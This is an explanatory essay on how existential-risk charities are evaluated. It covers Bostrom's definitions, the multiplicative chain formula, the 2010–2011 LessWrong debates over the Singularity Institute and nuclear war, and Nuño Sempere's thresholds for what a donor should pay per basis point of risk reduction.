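# Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of existential risk charities, and finding the lesser-known ones

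## What existential risk charities are and how their cost-effectiveness is expressed

Existential risk charities are non-profit organisations that try to reduce the risk of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They work on engineered pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI) and a few rarer dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody can observe their most important successes, because these are catastrophes that do not happen. Donors who want the largest reduction in risk per dollar therefore have to rely on estimates, most of which come from multiplying a few numbers together.

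### What counts as existential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside this category, however many people it kills, because humanity could recover. So does a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

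Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for the risk of a worldwide disaster, which may or may not be existential. Usage varies a good deal. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, interviewed two researchers for an early survey of the field, and its notes in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) include some definitions broad enough to cover the Second World War or a financial crisis. The United States Congress wrote both terms into law in 2022. Under govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, existential risk covers only human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to.

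The definition of existential risk affects which charities get funded. For example, if only extinction counts, a charity that plans how to feed people after a nuclear war gets credit only in scenarios where it keeps the last survivors alive. If permanent collapse counts too, the charity also gets credit where it keeps a damaged civilisation capable of rebuilding, and those scenarios may be far more likely.

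### Who does the work

Some of these charities do technical research, such as how to make AI systems behave reliably. Policy groups draft rules and advise officials, while advocacy groups try to reach the public through open letters, campaigns or films. Resilience organisations prepare for a possible disaster with food stocks, refuges or plans for rebuilding. Diplomatic organisations try to lower the chance of war by keeping experts and officials from rival states in contact. Field-building organisations train people and create institutions to do all of this work. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes one such programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months to teach them AI safety research. Many organisations do several of these things.

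A few organizations have dominated the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI that could outdo people at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of such AI, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the Oxford faculty that housed it had frozen hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. In early 2014 these two were the largest groups working on catastrophic risk in general, and each had a budget of only about $1.1 million a year. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy soon outgrew them all. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator,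 and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By 2023 it had made $330 million of grants on AI risk, more than any other funder. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all its causes.

### Why the method for malaria nets fails here

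GiveWell can estimate what it costs to prevent a death with mosquito nets. In August 2026, it explained its largest grant ever, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* that the grant will lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets, 46 million of which would not otherwise have reached anyone, and will avert about 67,000 deaths. That works out to about $4,100 per death averted.

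Those estimates rest on measured data. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* starts from a pooled analysis of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a net. The analysis found that handing out nets cuts malaria cases by 45%. Net campaigns reach the provinces at different times, so for the Congo grant GiveWell also compared child deaths in households that lived fairly close together on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recent nets. Surveys showed how fast the benefit fades, with more than 80% of infants sleeping under a net just after a campaign and about 50% two years later. The estimates still depend on many judgements, especially about how many Congolese children die of malaria, but a better survey could correct those judgements.

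None of this is possible for extinction, because a trial needs many units, some treated and some not, and there is only one world, in which extinction can happen at most once. Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* notes that nobody can test whether an intervention prevented an existential catastrophe until the catastrophe happens, when the answer is of little use.

Humanity's survival is also poor evidence that a charity reduced the risk. Suppose the risk over a century is 1 in 6, so humanity has an 83.33% chance of surviving. A charity that reduced the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would raise that chance to 83.34%, so survival would be almost equally likely with or without the charity.

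Attribution is a separate problem. Campos and Schiff point out that even when no disaster comes, it is hard to credit the good outcome to any one effort. A new safety law may follow years of work by a dozen groups, several civil servants and a legislator. Each group can truthfully report that it contributed, but if each claims even a fifth of the credit, the total comes to more than 100%.

Coefficient Giving funds both kinds of cause. It paid $212 million towards the Congo nets, based on GiveWell's calculation. But Coefficient Giving (2025) calls formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" for a goal such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Other evaluators similarly count intermediate outputs, such as papers, laws passed or minutes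 of video watched. They can count these exactly but only guess at the connection to risk, which they draw through a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to make catastrophe less likely.

### The chain formula

Anyone who wants a figure in basis points has to turn that chain of steps into numbers. The usual way is to multiply five of them:

*risk reduced = total risk × share of that risk the work bears on × chance of success × proportional cut in that share if the work succeeds × share of the result that would not have happened anyway*

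The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a charity with a budget of $2 million campaigns for a law that would make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus by post.

| Factor | Invented value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk this century | 5% | 5% |
| Share that comes from engineered pandemics | 20% | 1% |
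| Chance that the campaign succeeds | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cut in pandemic risk if it does | 10% | 0.001% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 0.0005% |

The last line is 0.05 basis points. Dividing $2 million by 0.05 gives a cost of $40 million per basis point. Whether that is cheap depends on how much a basis point is worth to the donor, which can't be calculated from the formula.

If the chance of success were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same charity with the same plan would cost $400 million per basis point. Very few people could determine from evidence which of those two chances a campaign of this sort has.

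The first factor is little more certain. Many people who study the subject put the chance of extinction within a century between 1% and 20%, according to *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. With the other four numbers held fixed, the invented charity's cost per basis point falls from $200 million at 1% to $10 million at 20%. The guide also warns of a selection effect, since people who think the risks are large are more likely to choose to study them.

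For the second factor, evaluators often use the rough guesses for the next hundred years in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put total existential risk at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. (Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so his total is not quite comparable to the 1% to 20% range.) These guesses count heavily against nuclear work. If the invented charity ran a nuclear campaign instead of one for the DNA law, with Ord's 1 in 1,000 replacing the first two factors and the other three unchanged, the cost would again be $400 million per basis point. A nuclear charity would need to be ten times as effective, or cost a tenth as much, to match the original example.

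Because the formula multiplies its five factors, errors in them compound. If three of the factors could each be ten times too high or ten times too low, the most optimistic estimate will be a million times the most pessimistic one. The formula works better for comparing two charities that work on the same danger, because the first two factors are then identical and cancel out. The comparison then depends on which campaign is more likely to succeed, how much it would achieve, and who else would have done the work. People with experience of laws and laboratories can at least debate those questions.

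A charity's score in basis points can also fall when an evaluator becomes more worried about a danger the charity doesn't work on. Eliminating a 1% risk lowers total existential risk by 100 basis points if humanity faces no other danger. If there is also an independent 50% chance of existential catastrophe from something else, it lowers the total by only 50, because half the time the other catastrophe would have happened anyway.

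### What one more dollar does

The last factor in the chain is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation or the donation. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same research, a grant to her may change little, since one of them would probably have found her results anyway. GiveWell could estimate the counterfactual share for the Congo nets at one half, 46 million out of 92 million, by looking at what other funders had planned, but no comparable record exists for an AI policy group.

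The $40 million in the example is an average over the whole budget, but a donor is deciding about the next dollar, or marginal donation. An organisation may have spent its first million on a brilliant director and have no comparably good use for a third million. Its room for more funding is the amount of extra money it could turn into additional useful work. A charity's size is a bad guide to how much room it has. The forum post *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* explains that the Against Malaria Foundation could still use more money after receiving $276 million, because the grant covers one country for three years. A small charity with several years of spending in the bank may have less room for more funding.

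Everything so far assumes that the work lowers risk. Doubt about whether it does is called sign uncertainty, and some of the strongest examples come from AI. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its attention to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation close to the centre of the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious concerns about whether the programme's effect had been good or bad.

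This kind of doubt damages an estimate more than ordinary imprecision does. Suppose the invented charity has a 60% chance of lowering risk by 0.05 basis points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain shrinks to 0.01 basis points, and the price rises from $40 million to $200 million. If the two chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero.

Donors have to work out how to use factors like these to compare organisations that are well known in the field, and how to find organisations that hardly anyone has looked at. In 2014, after conversations with two people, Open Philanthropy listed seven groups working on catastrophic risk in general. It said it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce risk, or of what the existing groups had achieved.

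## The 2011 dispute over the Singularity Institute and the plan to look elsewhere

Small donors had been arguing over the same gap since 2010, mostly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many members supported the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to work out how to build "Friendly AI", AI whose aims would stay good for people however capable it became. Nobody could show that this work had lowered any risk, so donors first argued about whether outsiders could see well enough what the institute was doing.

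### The call for transparency in 2010

In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but it did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. The same year a LessWrong member who posted as multifoliaterose criticised the institute more harshly. He agreed that reducing existential risk mattered more in the end than aid to poor countries, but he did not find the institute transparent or accountable enough to be credible. He advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor picks a recipient, and to wait for a better organisation.

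He reasoned that people fool themselves more easily than they fool others, so a charity that lets outsiders check its work is less likely to be wrong about itself. For charities that don't, he proposed assuming the worst, a rule he took from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky answered that the worst case is not the right basis for a bet, and that multifoliaterose had never said how much transparency would be enough. He had a point, because anyone who applied the rule literally would judge a good research group with a poor website as harshly as a fraud.

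The first version of the post had also recommended two of GiveWell's top-ranked health charities over the institute. Another commenter argued that this made no sense for a donor who cared mainly about existential risk. If the institute did harm, that donor would do better to burn the money than donate it there, so the health charities were irrelevant. If it did good, the health charities could compete only through a slight, indirect effect on existential risk. The donor should instead compare the institute with other ways of reducing that risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute or a fund set up for the purpose. Multifoliaterose accepted this and removed the health charities from the post.

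He then promised to give the institute $2,000 in a year if GiveWell had by then awarded it two stars for donors interested in existential risk. Someone replying on the institute's behalf said that it wanted GiveWell's approval, but that GiveWell had no objective way to evaluate this kind of work. "For that matter, neither do we, at least not directly," the person added. This is a bigger problem than sparse accounts, because disclosure could not have solved it.

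With so little to measure, some donors judged by tone. One monthly donor wrote that Yudkowsky's dismissive answer had done more than anything else to persuade him to stop giving. Another reader said that Yudkowsky's later comment, which was wearier and more open, had raised his confidence in the institute more than anything else in the recent discussion, though neither comment contained any news about the research.

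In February 2014, Multifoliaterose added a note saying that he had miscommunicated and that his criticisms did not apply to the institute as it was then.

### The matching appeal of summer 2011

The Singularity Institute (2011) posted its next fundraising appeal on LessWrong. About twenty backers had promised to match every donation until 31 August, up to $125,000. If donors gave the full amount, the appeal would raise $250,000 for research and for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Since the start of 2010 the institute had held a Summit and helped the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on superhuman AI. In the coming year it planned to publish three chapters in an academic book, several other papers and a list of open research problems. It also planned to be more transparent by building a simpler website with its planning and policy documents, which was part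 of what its critics had wanted in 2010.

These are all intermediate outputs, and the appeal included no estimate of how much any of them would reduce risk. Its claim that readers could "double" their impact is true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money. If they would have given the $125,000 anyway, a donor who sent $100 added only $100.

In the comments, one sceptic wrote that nobody on LessWrong disputed the value of substantially reducing existential risk. The disagreement was over whether the institute could "non-trivially" reduce it, and whether it was the most effective way to do so. A supporter replied that he would be glad to hear of anyone doing more. The sceptic, who hoped to become an AI researcher himself, responded with a calculation, while Multifoliaterose planned to look for others who were doing more.

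### The sceptic's arithmetic

The sceptic expected the field, by default, to produce a "hacked-together" AI, built without sound statistics or careful software engineering. He used P for the chance that such a system would end in disaster. He thought the institute's approach would cut that risk by 90% if it were used, but gave it only a 0.1% chance of replacing the default. He thought working with ordinary AI researchers to make their methods more principled would cut the risk by only 10%, but gave that a 30% chance.

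| | Institute's approach | Working within the AI field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of replacing the default | 0.1% | 30% |
| Risk if it does | 0.1P | 0.9P |
| Expected risk overall | 0.9991P | 0.97P |
| Expected reduction | 0.0009P | 0.03P |

The third row shows the expected risk, with each outcome weighted by its chance. This is 0.999 × P plus 0.001 × 0.1P for the institute, and 0.7 × P plus 0.3 × 0.9P for the other approach. The other approach's expected reduction in risk is about 33 times the institute's. If P were 10%, the institute would remove 0.9 basis points of risk in expectation and the other approach would remove 30.

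Almost all of that advantage comes from the sceptic's estimates of each approach's chance of success. The institute's approach is nine times better if it succeeds (a 90% cut against a 10% cut), but he thought it 300 times less likely to succeed, and 300 divided by 9 is 33. A supporter who put the institute's chance at 3.3% instead of 0.1% would have rated the two equally, and one who put it at 5% would have preferred the institute. The sceptic admitted that he was judging the institute's prospects purely as an outsider.

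Another commenter asked why a slightly safer project would help unless it replaced a more dangerous one. The sceptic replied that he hoped the careful project would finish first, and that even partial successes would persuade the rest of the field to copy its methods. The 30% is therefore a guess about whether the field will change how it works.

The calculation leaves out money, which makes it a poor guide to giving. Changing a whole field would presumably take far more money than running one small institute, and if it took 33 times as much, a dollar would do equal good in either place. The sceptic also saw the large amount of related research already under way as an advantage of the mainstream approach. That research does make the approach more likely to win, but it also means that more of the result would happen without the donor.

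The sceptic also gave donors in August 2011 nowhere better to send $100. When a commenter pointed out that he had named no person or programme, he said his only specific plan was to get a post, probably at a university, that would let him hire smart people to work on the problem. He worried that this was "slightly self-serving". Someone else suggested that the institute could do much the same through its own programme for associate researchers. His calculation may still have been sound as an argument for a career.

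### Whether nuclear war counts

Multifoliaterose wanted to find existential risk charities other than the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that over the coming months he would investigate the non-profits affiliated with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the forum entry *Nuclear Threat Initiative* describes as working against catastrophes from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A reader objected that, as far as he knew, nuclear war was not an existential risk.

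Multifoliaterose agreed that a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but he had indirect effects in mind. A war might cripple civilisation so badly that it never recovered enough to reach what commenters in the thread called a positive singularity, meaning the arrival of superhuman AI that turns out well. Or civilisation might recover but stay unstable, and people in unstable societies would probably take fewer precautions with dangerous technology. He estimated that these effects made the chance of a positive singularity 0.1% to 1% lower than it would be if there were no nuclear war. In the terms used here, that is a reduction of 10 to 100 basis points in humanity's chance of a good future. The low end happens to match the 1 in 1,000 that Ord later gave for nuclear war.

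A commenter who seems to have been steven0461, the most careful of the doubters, showed what the estimate implied by splitting it into three probabilities:

*loss = chance of nuclear war × chance that the war prevents a good future that would otherwise have come × chance that a good future would otherwise have come*

The first probability is 1/5 and the last is 1/4, which multiply to 1/20, so the middle one has to be 20 times the original estimate, or 2% to 20%. The split was useful because people could argue about the middle number directly. Steven0461 could not think of a mechanism that would make recovery impossible in the long term, though he allowed that there might be one. Others suggested a lack of fuel, since the first industrial societies relied on coal and oil that were easy to reach, and survivors might find much of that gone. One reader replied that there was enough coal left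 for about a hundred years, and another asked how people without industrial machinery would dig it up, but nobody in the thread had figures.

Commenters also questioned whether preventing nuclear war would lower existential risk. One suspected, unhappily, that a nuclear war would lower it overall, because people would have longer to think about dangerous technology while they rebuilt. Steven0461 listed further effects that might point either way. For example, survivors might take catastrophes more seriously, and power would pass to countries that had stayed out of the war. He also warned that nuclear war is so plainly horrible that people want to believe it is bad by every measure, and may look harder for reasons to think so. Even if preventing nuclear war lowers existential risk on average, a particular measure could raise it if the wars it prevents are unusual.

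Multifoliaterose thought that a damaged world would lose more from less clear thinking than it would gain from extra time. He also argued that uncertainty about this mattered less than it seemed to. If the odds are 2:1 that preventing a war lowers existential risk rather than raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is 2/3 minus 1/3, or a third of what it would be if prevention were certain to lower the risk. That is still roughly the same order of magnitude.

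The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on both assumptions. Less than a twentieth of the benefit remains at odds of 11:10, and none remains at 2:1 if the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for 2:1 specifically, and steven0461 still put a substantial probability on the net effect being negative.

Later writers have relied even more on the indirect effects of nuclear war, because some of them think it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. One calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year. In two models from 2022, a full-scale nuclear war indirectly reduces the value of the long-term future by 7% and 24%. These figures are close to the 2% to 20% range from 2011, although a forum commenter who cited the models thought both were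 too high. In the discussion under *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one participant argued that an all-out war would also make it far more likely that a state released a secret arsenal of biological weapons. Someone replied by asking whether there was any evidence for this.

### What became of the search

Even if nuclear war counts as an existential risk, a nuclear charity has to make it less likely. Multifoliaterose estimated that a group that made nuclear war 1% less likely than before would gain between 0.1 and 1 basis points. The upper end is about the same as the 0.9 basis points for the Singularity Institute, based on the sceptic's numbers with P at 10%. The choice between them would then depend on cost, and the nuclear field had much more money. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* later put the Nuclear Threat Initiative's budget at $17 million to $18 million a year, about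 sixteen times what the Singularity Institute's successor had in 2014.

A prospective donor made a similar objection in another LessWrong exchange, about a year after the quarrel over transparency. He wrote that nuclear groups already had huge budgets, partly funded by Warren Buffett, and that after almost 70 years nobody could tell whether campaigners such as Einstein and Russell had lowered the risk or raised it. He added that Friendly AI would solve all the other problems at once. Multifoliaterose, who by then thought considerably better of the institute, granted that at first sight it seemed to have more room for funding, but replied that a field with too much money overall can still contain a good organisation that is short of it. He also agreed that the best people thinking about AI risk were at the institute, but said this did not make their efforts strong enough to have a noticeable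 effect on the problem.

He decided to wait. He already placed a high value on preventing nuclear war, but his confidence was so unstable that he thought learning more would do more good than donating. He also planned to look into the Foresight Institute, which worked on nanotechnology. This was a sensible plan for someone in his position, since a few months of reading was a small effort that might have redirected many people's donations.

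Searches turn up no published report of what he found, though he may have mentioned something in an easily missed comment on another thread. The plan does not seem to have produced an assessment of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's affiliates.

A 2012 LessWrong list of existential risk organisations named the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, FutureTech and Leverage Research, which consisted of people with close ties to the Singularity Institute. The list included no nuclear-security groups, and its one new name was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, run by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett. The author had also heard that a few people, including Huw Price at Cambridge, were trying to set up more.

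A reader asked which of these a donor should support. The author guessed the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, because the others either did not exist yet or had little track record. Judging charities by their track record is reasonable, but it makes it hard for new ones to get their first donations. The reader had also noticed another difficulty, which was that the people best placed to say which organisation did the most good per dollar probably worked for one of them.

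## What a donor should pay for a small cut in existential risk

A donor who knew exactly how much risk every organisation removed per dollar would still have to decide what counts as a good price. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) to get a price it could use for its own recommendations. Sempere wrote it some years before posting it on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. He says he couldn't produce it today, because he no longer believes funders behave in a way that makes the effort worthwhile.

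Two of his inputs are dated. He based his figure for the field's money on the roughly $10 billion that Open Philanthropy had at the time, and his figure for the number of people in AI safety on a count that 80,000 Hours published in 2022.

### Ten ways to estimate what a charity achieves

Before setting any price, Sempere rates ten methods by whether an evaluator could use them and whether one should. He rules out randomised trials as impossible and calls Shapley values "even more impossible". A Shapley value divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. This would stop a dozen groups from together claiming more than 100% of the credit for a law, but an evaluator would have to know what would have happened with each of the 4,096 possible combinations of those groups. As a rough substitute, Sempere marks down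 a charity's impact in proportion to the number of people or steps its success requires. Natural experiments are unlikely but not hopeless. For example, a fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected.

He gives a "maybe" to estimating the reduction in risk directly, with something like the chain formula. The estimate would let donors compare very different charities, but it is so subjective that other people may reject it and even the estimator may not trust it. He also gives a "maybe" to asking several people how much they value projects relative to one another and placing their answers on a single scale. This takes a lot of time and leaves the reasons for their answers obscure.

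He recommends only two methods without reservation, counting intermediate outputs and running sanity checks. An evaluator can count research papers, policy meetings or hours of mentoring, adjust them for quality, and hope that twice the output means roughly twice the impact. That works for two organisations that produce the same thing. If one writes papers and the other drafts laws, the evaluator has to guess how many papers a law is worth. Sanity checks avoid some of this guessing because they only need to support a decision. The evaluator asks whether the organisation is doing anything at all, whether the donor could fund something clearly better, and whether the price is absurdly high or low. The last check requires an upper and a lower threshold.

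Sempere rejects rubrics, in which an evaluator scores a charity against a checklist and adds up the points. He is right that a charity with twice as many points isn't necessarily twice as valuable, and could even be worse if the checklist gives too little weight to what matters most. But a rubric limits how much one wild guess can distort the result, while the chain formula multiplies the whole answer by that guess.

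He is also skeptical of copying other funders. He had planned to use the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, as his benchmark, but it spends only about an hour on each grant and SoGive could spend far longer. Copying also creates odd incentives. A funder may hold back, hoping another will pay for the project they both like best, or several funders may all reject a project because each assumes the others know something bad about it. He accepts expert intuition "in moderation", since evaluators don't yet have enough good estimates to do without it.

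### Three prices for the same basis point

People who ask how much a basis point is worth may mean any of three things. Sempere thinks confusing the three has inflated the value people put on projects for the long-term future.

One way to value a cut in existential risk is by how much good it would do. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. Sempere suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000, or even more. If each person has 40 years left, then at $50,000 a year the cut is worth about $1.6 trillion, not counting anyone yet to be born.

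Another is the price at which reducing existential risk would do as much good per dollar as a global health charity. It is based on the cost of saving a life rather than the value of one. GiveWell estimated that nets in the Congo cost $4,100 per death averted, and at that rate saving 800,000 lives would cost about $3.3 billion.

The remaining meaning is the lowest price at which a donor can buy a basis point. This depends on which projects exist and how well they work, so it can't be calculated from the value of lives.

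Sempere uses headphones to explain the difference between what something is worth and what a buyer should pay for it. He estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would pay $6,000 if he had no alternative, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake.

Only the lowest available price helps a donor choose between existential risk charities. The invented DNA-screening charity from earlier, at $40 million per basis point, looks about 80 times better than nets and, if a basis point is worth $1.6 trillion, 40,000 times better than it needs to be. It would still pass both tests comfortably if its campaign were ten times less likely to succeed, but so would many other charities, good and bad. The comparison with nets can help a donor decide whether to fund existential risk work at all, but one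 who has already decided to fund it needs to know whether another charity offers the same reduction for $10 million.

Even the comparison with nets depends on beliefs about AI. A commenter on SoGive's earlier post, *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, pointed out that a child saved from malaria gains about 40 years of life in normal times but only 5 if extinction is 5 years away. A health charity would then have to save a life for £625 instead of £5,000 to do the same good per pound. The correction is that large only if extinction is certain. If the chance of extinction in five years is 10%, the child's expected gain falls by about 9%.

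### Earlier prices from the forum

Most of the earlier prices come from one discussion. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), forum member Linch asked what effective altruists (EAs), people who try to do as much good as they can with their money, should pay to cut existential risk by one basis point. Linch supported paying about $100 million, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, Linch leaned weakly against funding the work immediately but favoured research and seed money. Linch opposed paying far above $10 billion.

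| Who | Price per basis point | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on SoGive's earlier post | $1 million | A guess at what work to slow down AI could achieve |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | Intuition, checked by imagining the trade in reverse |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | An assumption that one fund's grants are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as health grants |
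| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | Worked back from one unnamed project |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | A guess at how much risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion |
| Oliver Habryka | About $1 billion | "Very rough gut estimate" |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Cost of saving 7 billion people at $5,000 each |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | A conservative estimate for faster responses to new pathogens |
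| Sempere, in 2021 | $70 billion or more | Like Khorton's, with future people included |

The highest three figures are based on what the reduction is worth, unlike most of the rest. Khorton multiplied 7 billion people by $5,000 and took 0.01% of the result. Sempere assumed a steady population of 7 billion, valued each future year at $5,000 per person, and counted each year 5% less than the one before, which makes the total 20 times larger. He said these figures were more like upper bounds, because there were probably much cheaper ways to buy the same reduction. His later low threshold of $5.4 million is about 13,000 times smaller than his 2021 figure, mostly because he no longer based it on the value of the future.

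The $20 billion figure comes from an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives the price of one basis point. Linch found this baffling, since funders seemed to have much cheaper projects available. Another commenter explained that the estimate covered only research into faster responses to new pathogens, that Open Philanthropy had meant it to be conservative, and that Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The estimate was a lower bound on cost-effectiveness, for comparing long-term work with global health. Linch replied that it was not obviously a good lower bound, because $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 per living person saved, about five times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. Spending at that price easily beats nets only if the donor also counts future people.

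Stein-Perlman and Skade came closer to the price a donor needs. Stein-Perlman first estimated that $50 million could comfortably buy a basis point. He then imagined taking $100 million from organisations working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point, and found that he would absolutely refuse. He lowered his answer to $25 million of this money if it is well directed, or $50 million as people actually spend it. Imagining the trade is a useful check, because people who ask what would surely be enough tend to name too high a price.

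Skade guessed that existential risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion, which works out at $154 million per basis point. He also guessed that the risk would be 17% if the movement lost all $50 billion, an average of about $71 million per basis point. By these guesses, the last $2 billion reduces risk less than half as much per dollar as the whole sum does. The $154 million figure is the relevant one for a donor adding to the money the movement already has.

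These answers are less independent than they look in a list. In September 2022 Linch described the $100 million to $1 billion range as off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and worried that others would build on it. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa had already used Linch's figure to derive prices for other things in an unpublished document. SoGive had tentatively adopted the median of the forum's answers, £750 million or about $1 billion, as its standard. Vasco Grilo gathered a slightly different set of answers and uses a median equivalent to about $460 million per basis point in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. Taking a median limits the effect of one extreme guess, but it doesn't help if several people anchored on the same guess. Kiely said he had used "a wrong method", since he had assumed the cost-effectiveness of the grants and worked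 backwards to the price.

One of the prices Sempere lists is wrong. It comes from a software model that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built to compare charitable projects across causes. Sempere says the model's default settings give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which he converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 83 times higher.

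The 0.6% comes from the comments on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, where someone multiplied together the settings for a very large AI project with about a 3% chance of success. A member of the model's team advised readers there to put "very little trust" in the default parameters, because the team had struggled to agree on them. The corrected range therefore shows how to use the model but isn't much evidence about what AI projects cost.

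### A price worth accepting and a price worth refusing

To set his low threshold, Sempere imagines that the people trying to reduce existential risk spend all their money and bring the risk down to zero. He thinks this would be a good outcome, so they should be eager to buy any single basis point of reduction at the average price, which is their total money divided by the number of basis points removed.

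He put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk at 7% to 30%, over roughly the next hundred years. The geometric midpoint of a range, which is the square root of the product of its two ends, suits quantities that could be several times too high or too low. It gives $6.7 billion for the money and about 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points, for the risk, which works out to $4.6 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation, which drew many values from each range, gave an average of about $5.4 million and a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million.

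He calls this a minimum willingness to pay. Because it is the lowest price, it is the hardest for a charity to meet. Donors should enthusiastically fund a charity that reduces risk for less than this, but one that costs more may still be the best available.

If the field's money doubles and the risk stays the same, this threshold doubles. In the 2021 discussion, one commenter thought the effective altruism movement might have $50 billion for all its causes. Using that sum in Sempere's calculation would raise the threshold from $4.6 million to about $34 million. A donor who uses the $5.4 million figure today is therefore relying on an old guess about how much money other donors have.

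At the other end, Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could realistically organise against a threat such as AI or a pandemic. This "mega Manhattan project" would employ 10 million to 100 million people, pay each of them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and last 5 to 50 years. The cheapest version costs $1 trillion and the most expensive $1,000 trillion, with a geometric midpoint of about $32 trillion. He assumed the project would take the risk from 100% to zero, so he divided the cost by 10,000 basis points and got about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. A donor should turn down any charity that costs more than this per basis point.

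Dividing by 10,000 favors the imaginary project, because it assumes that catastrophe is certain without it. If the risk were 1 in 6, Ord's figure, the same $32 trillion would remove only 1,667 basis points, and the threshold would rise to about $19 billion. Sempere concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't logically limit what a small donor should pay, since a small group may care more about the future. But he argues that a method that costs more than $3 billion per basis point couldn't solve the problem even if everyone joined in, and he takes that as a sign of gross inefficiency.

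That reply is weaker for a one-off campaign that nobody meant to scale up. But a better argument for the threshold, which Sempere doesn't use here, is that it is close to $3.3 billion, the price at which cutting the risk saves as many living people per dollar as mosquito nets do. Above that price, a donor who cares mainly about people alive today would do better to buy nets.

### The price of AI safety research

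These two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, and many charities will fall between them. Sempere therefore added a comparison with additional technical AI safety research, which a donor could actually fund. His example is MATS, a programme that gives promising researchers mentors in the field. If a charity is less cost-effective than this, the donor might as well fund researchers instead.

He started from the whole AI safety community because he found its total effect easier to imagine than one person's. To estimate a single researcher's effect, he would have had to multiply the chance that their approach is sound by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and he had little feel for numbers that small.

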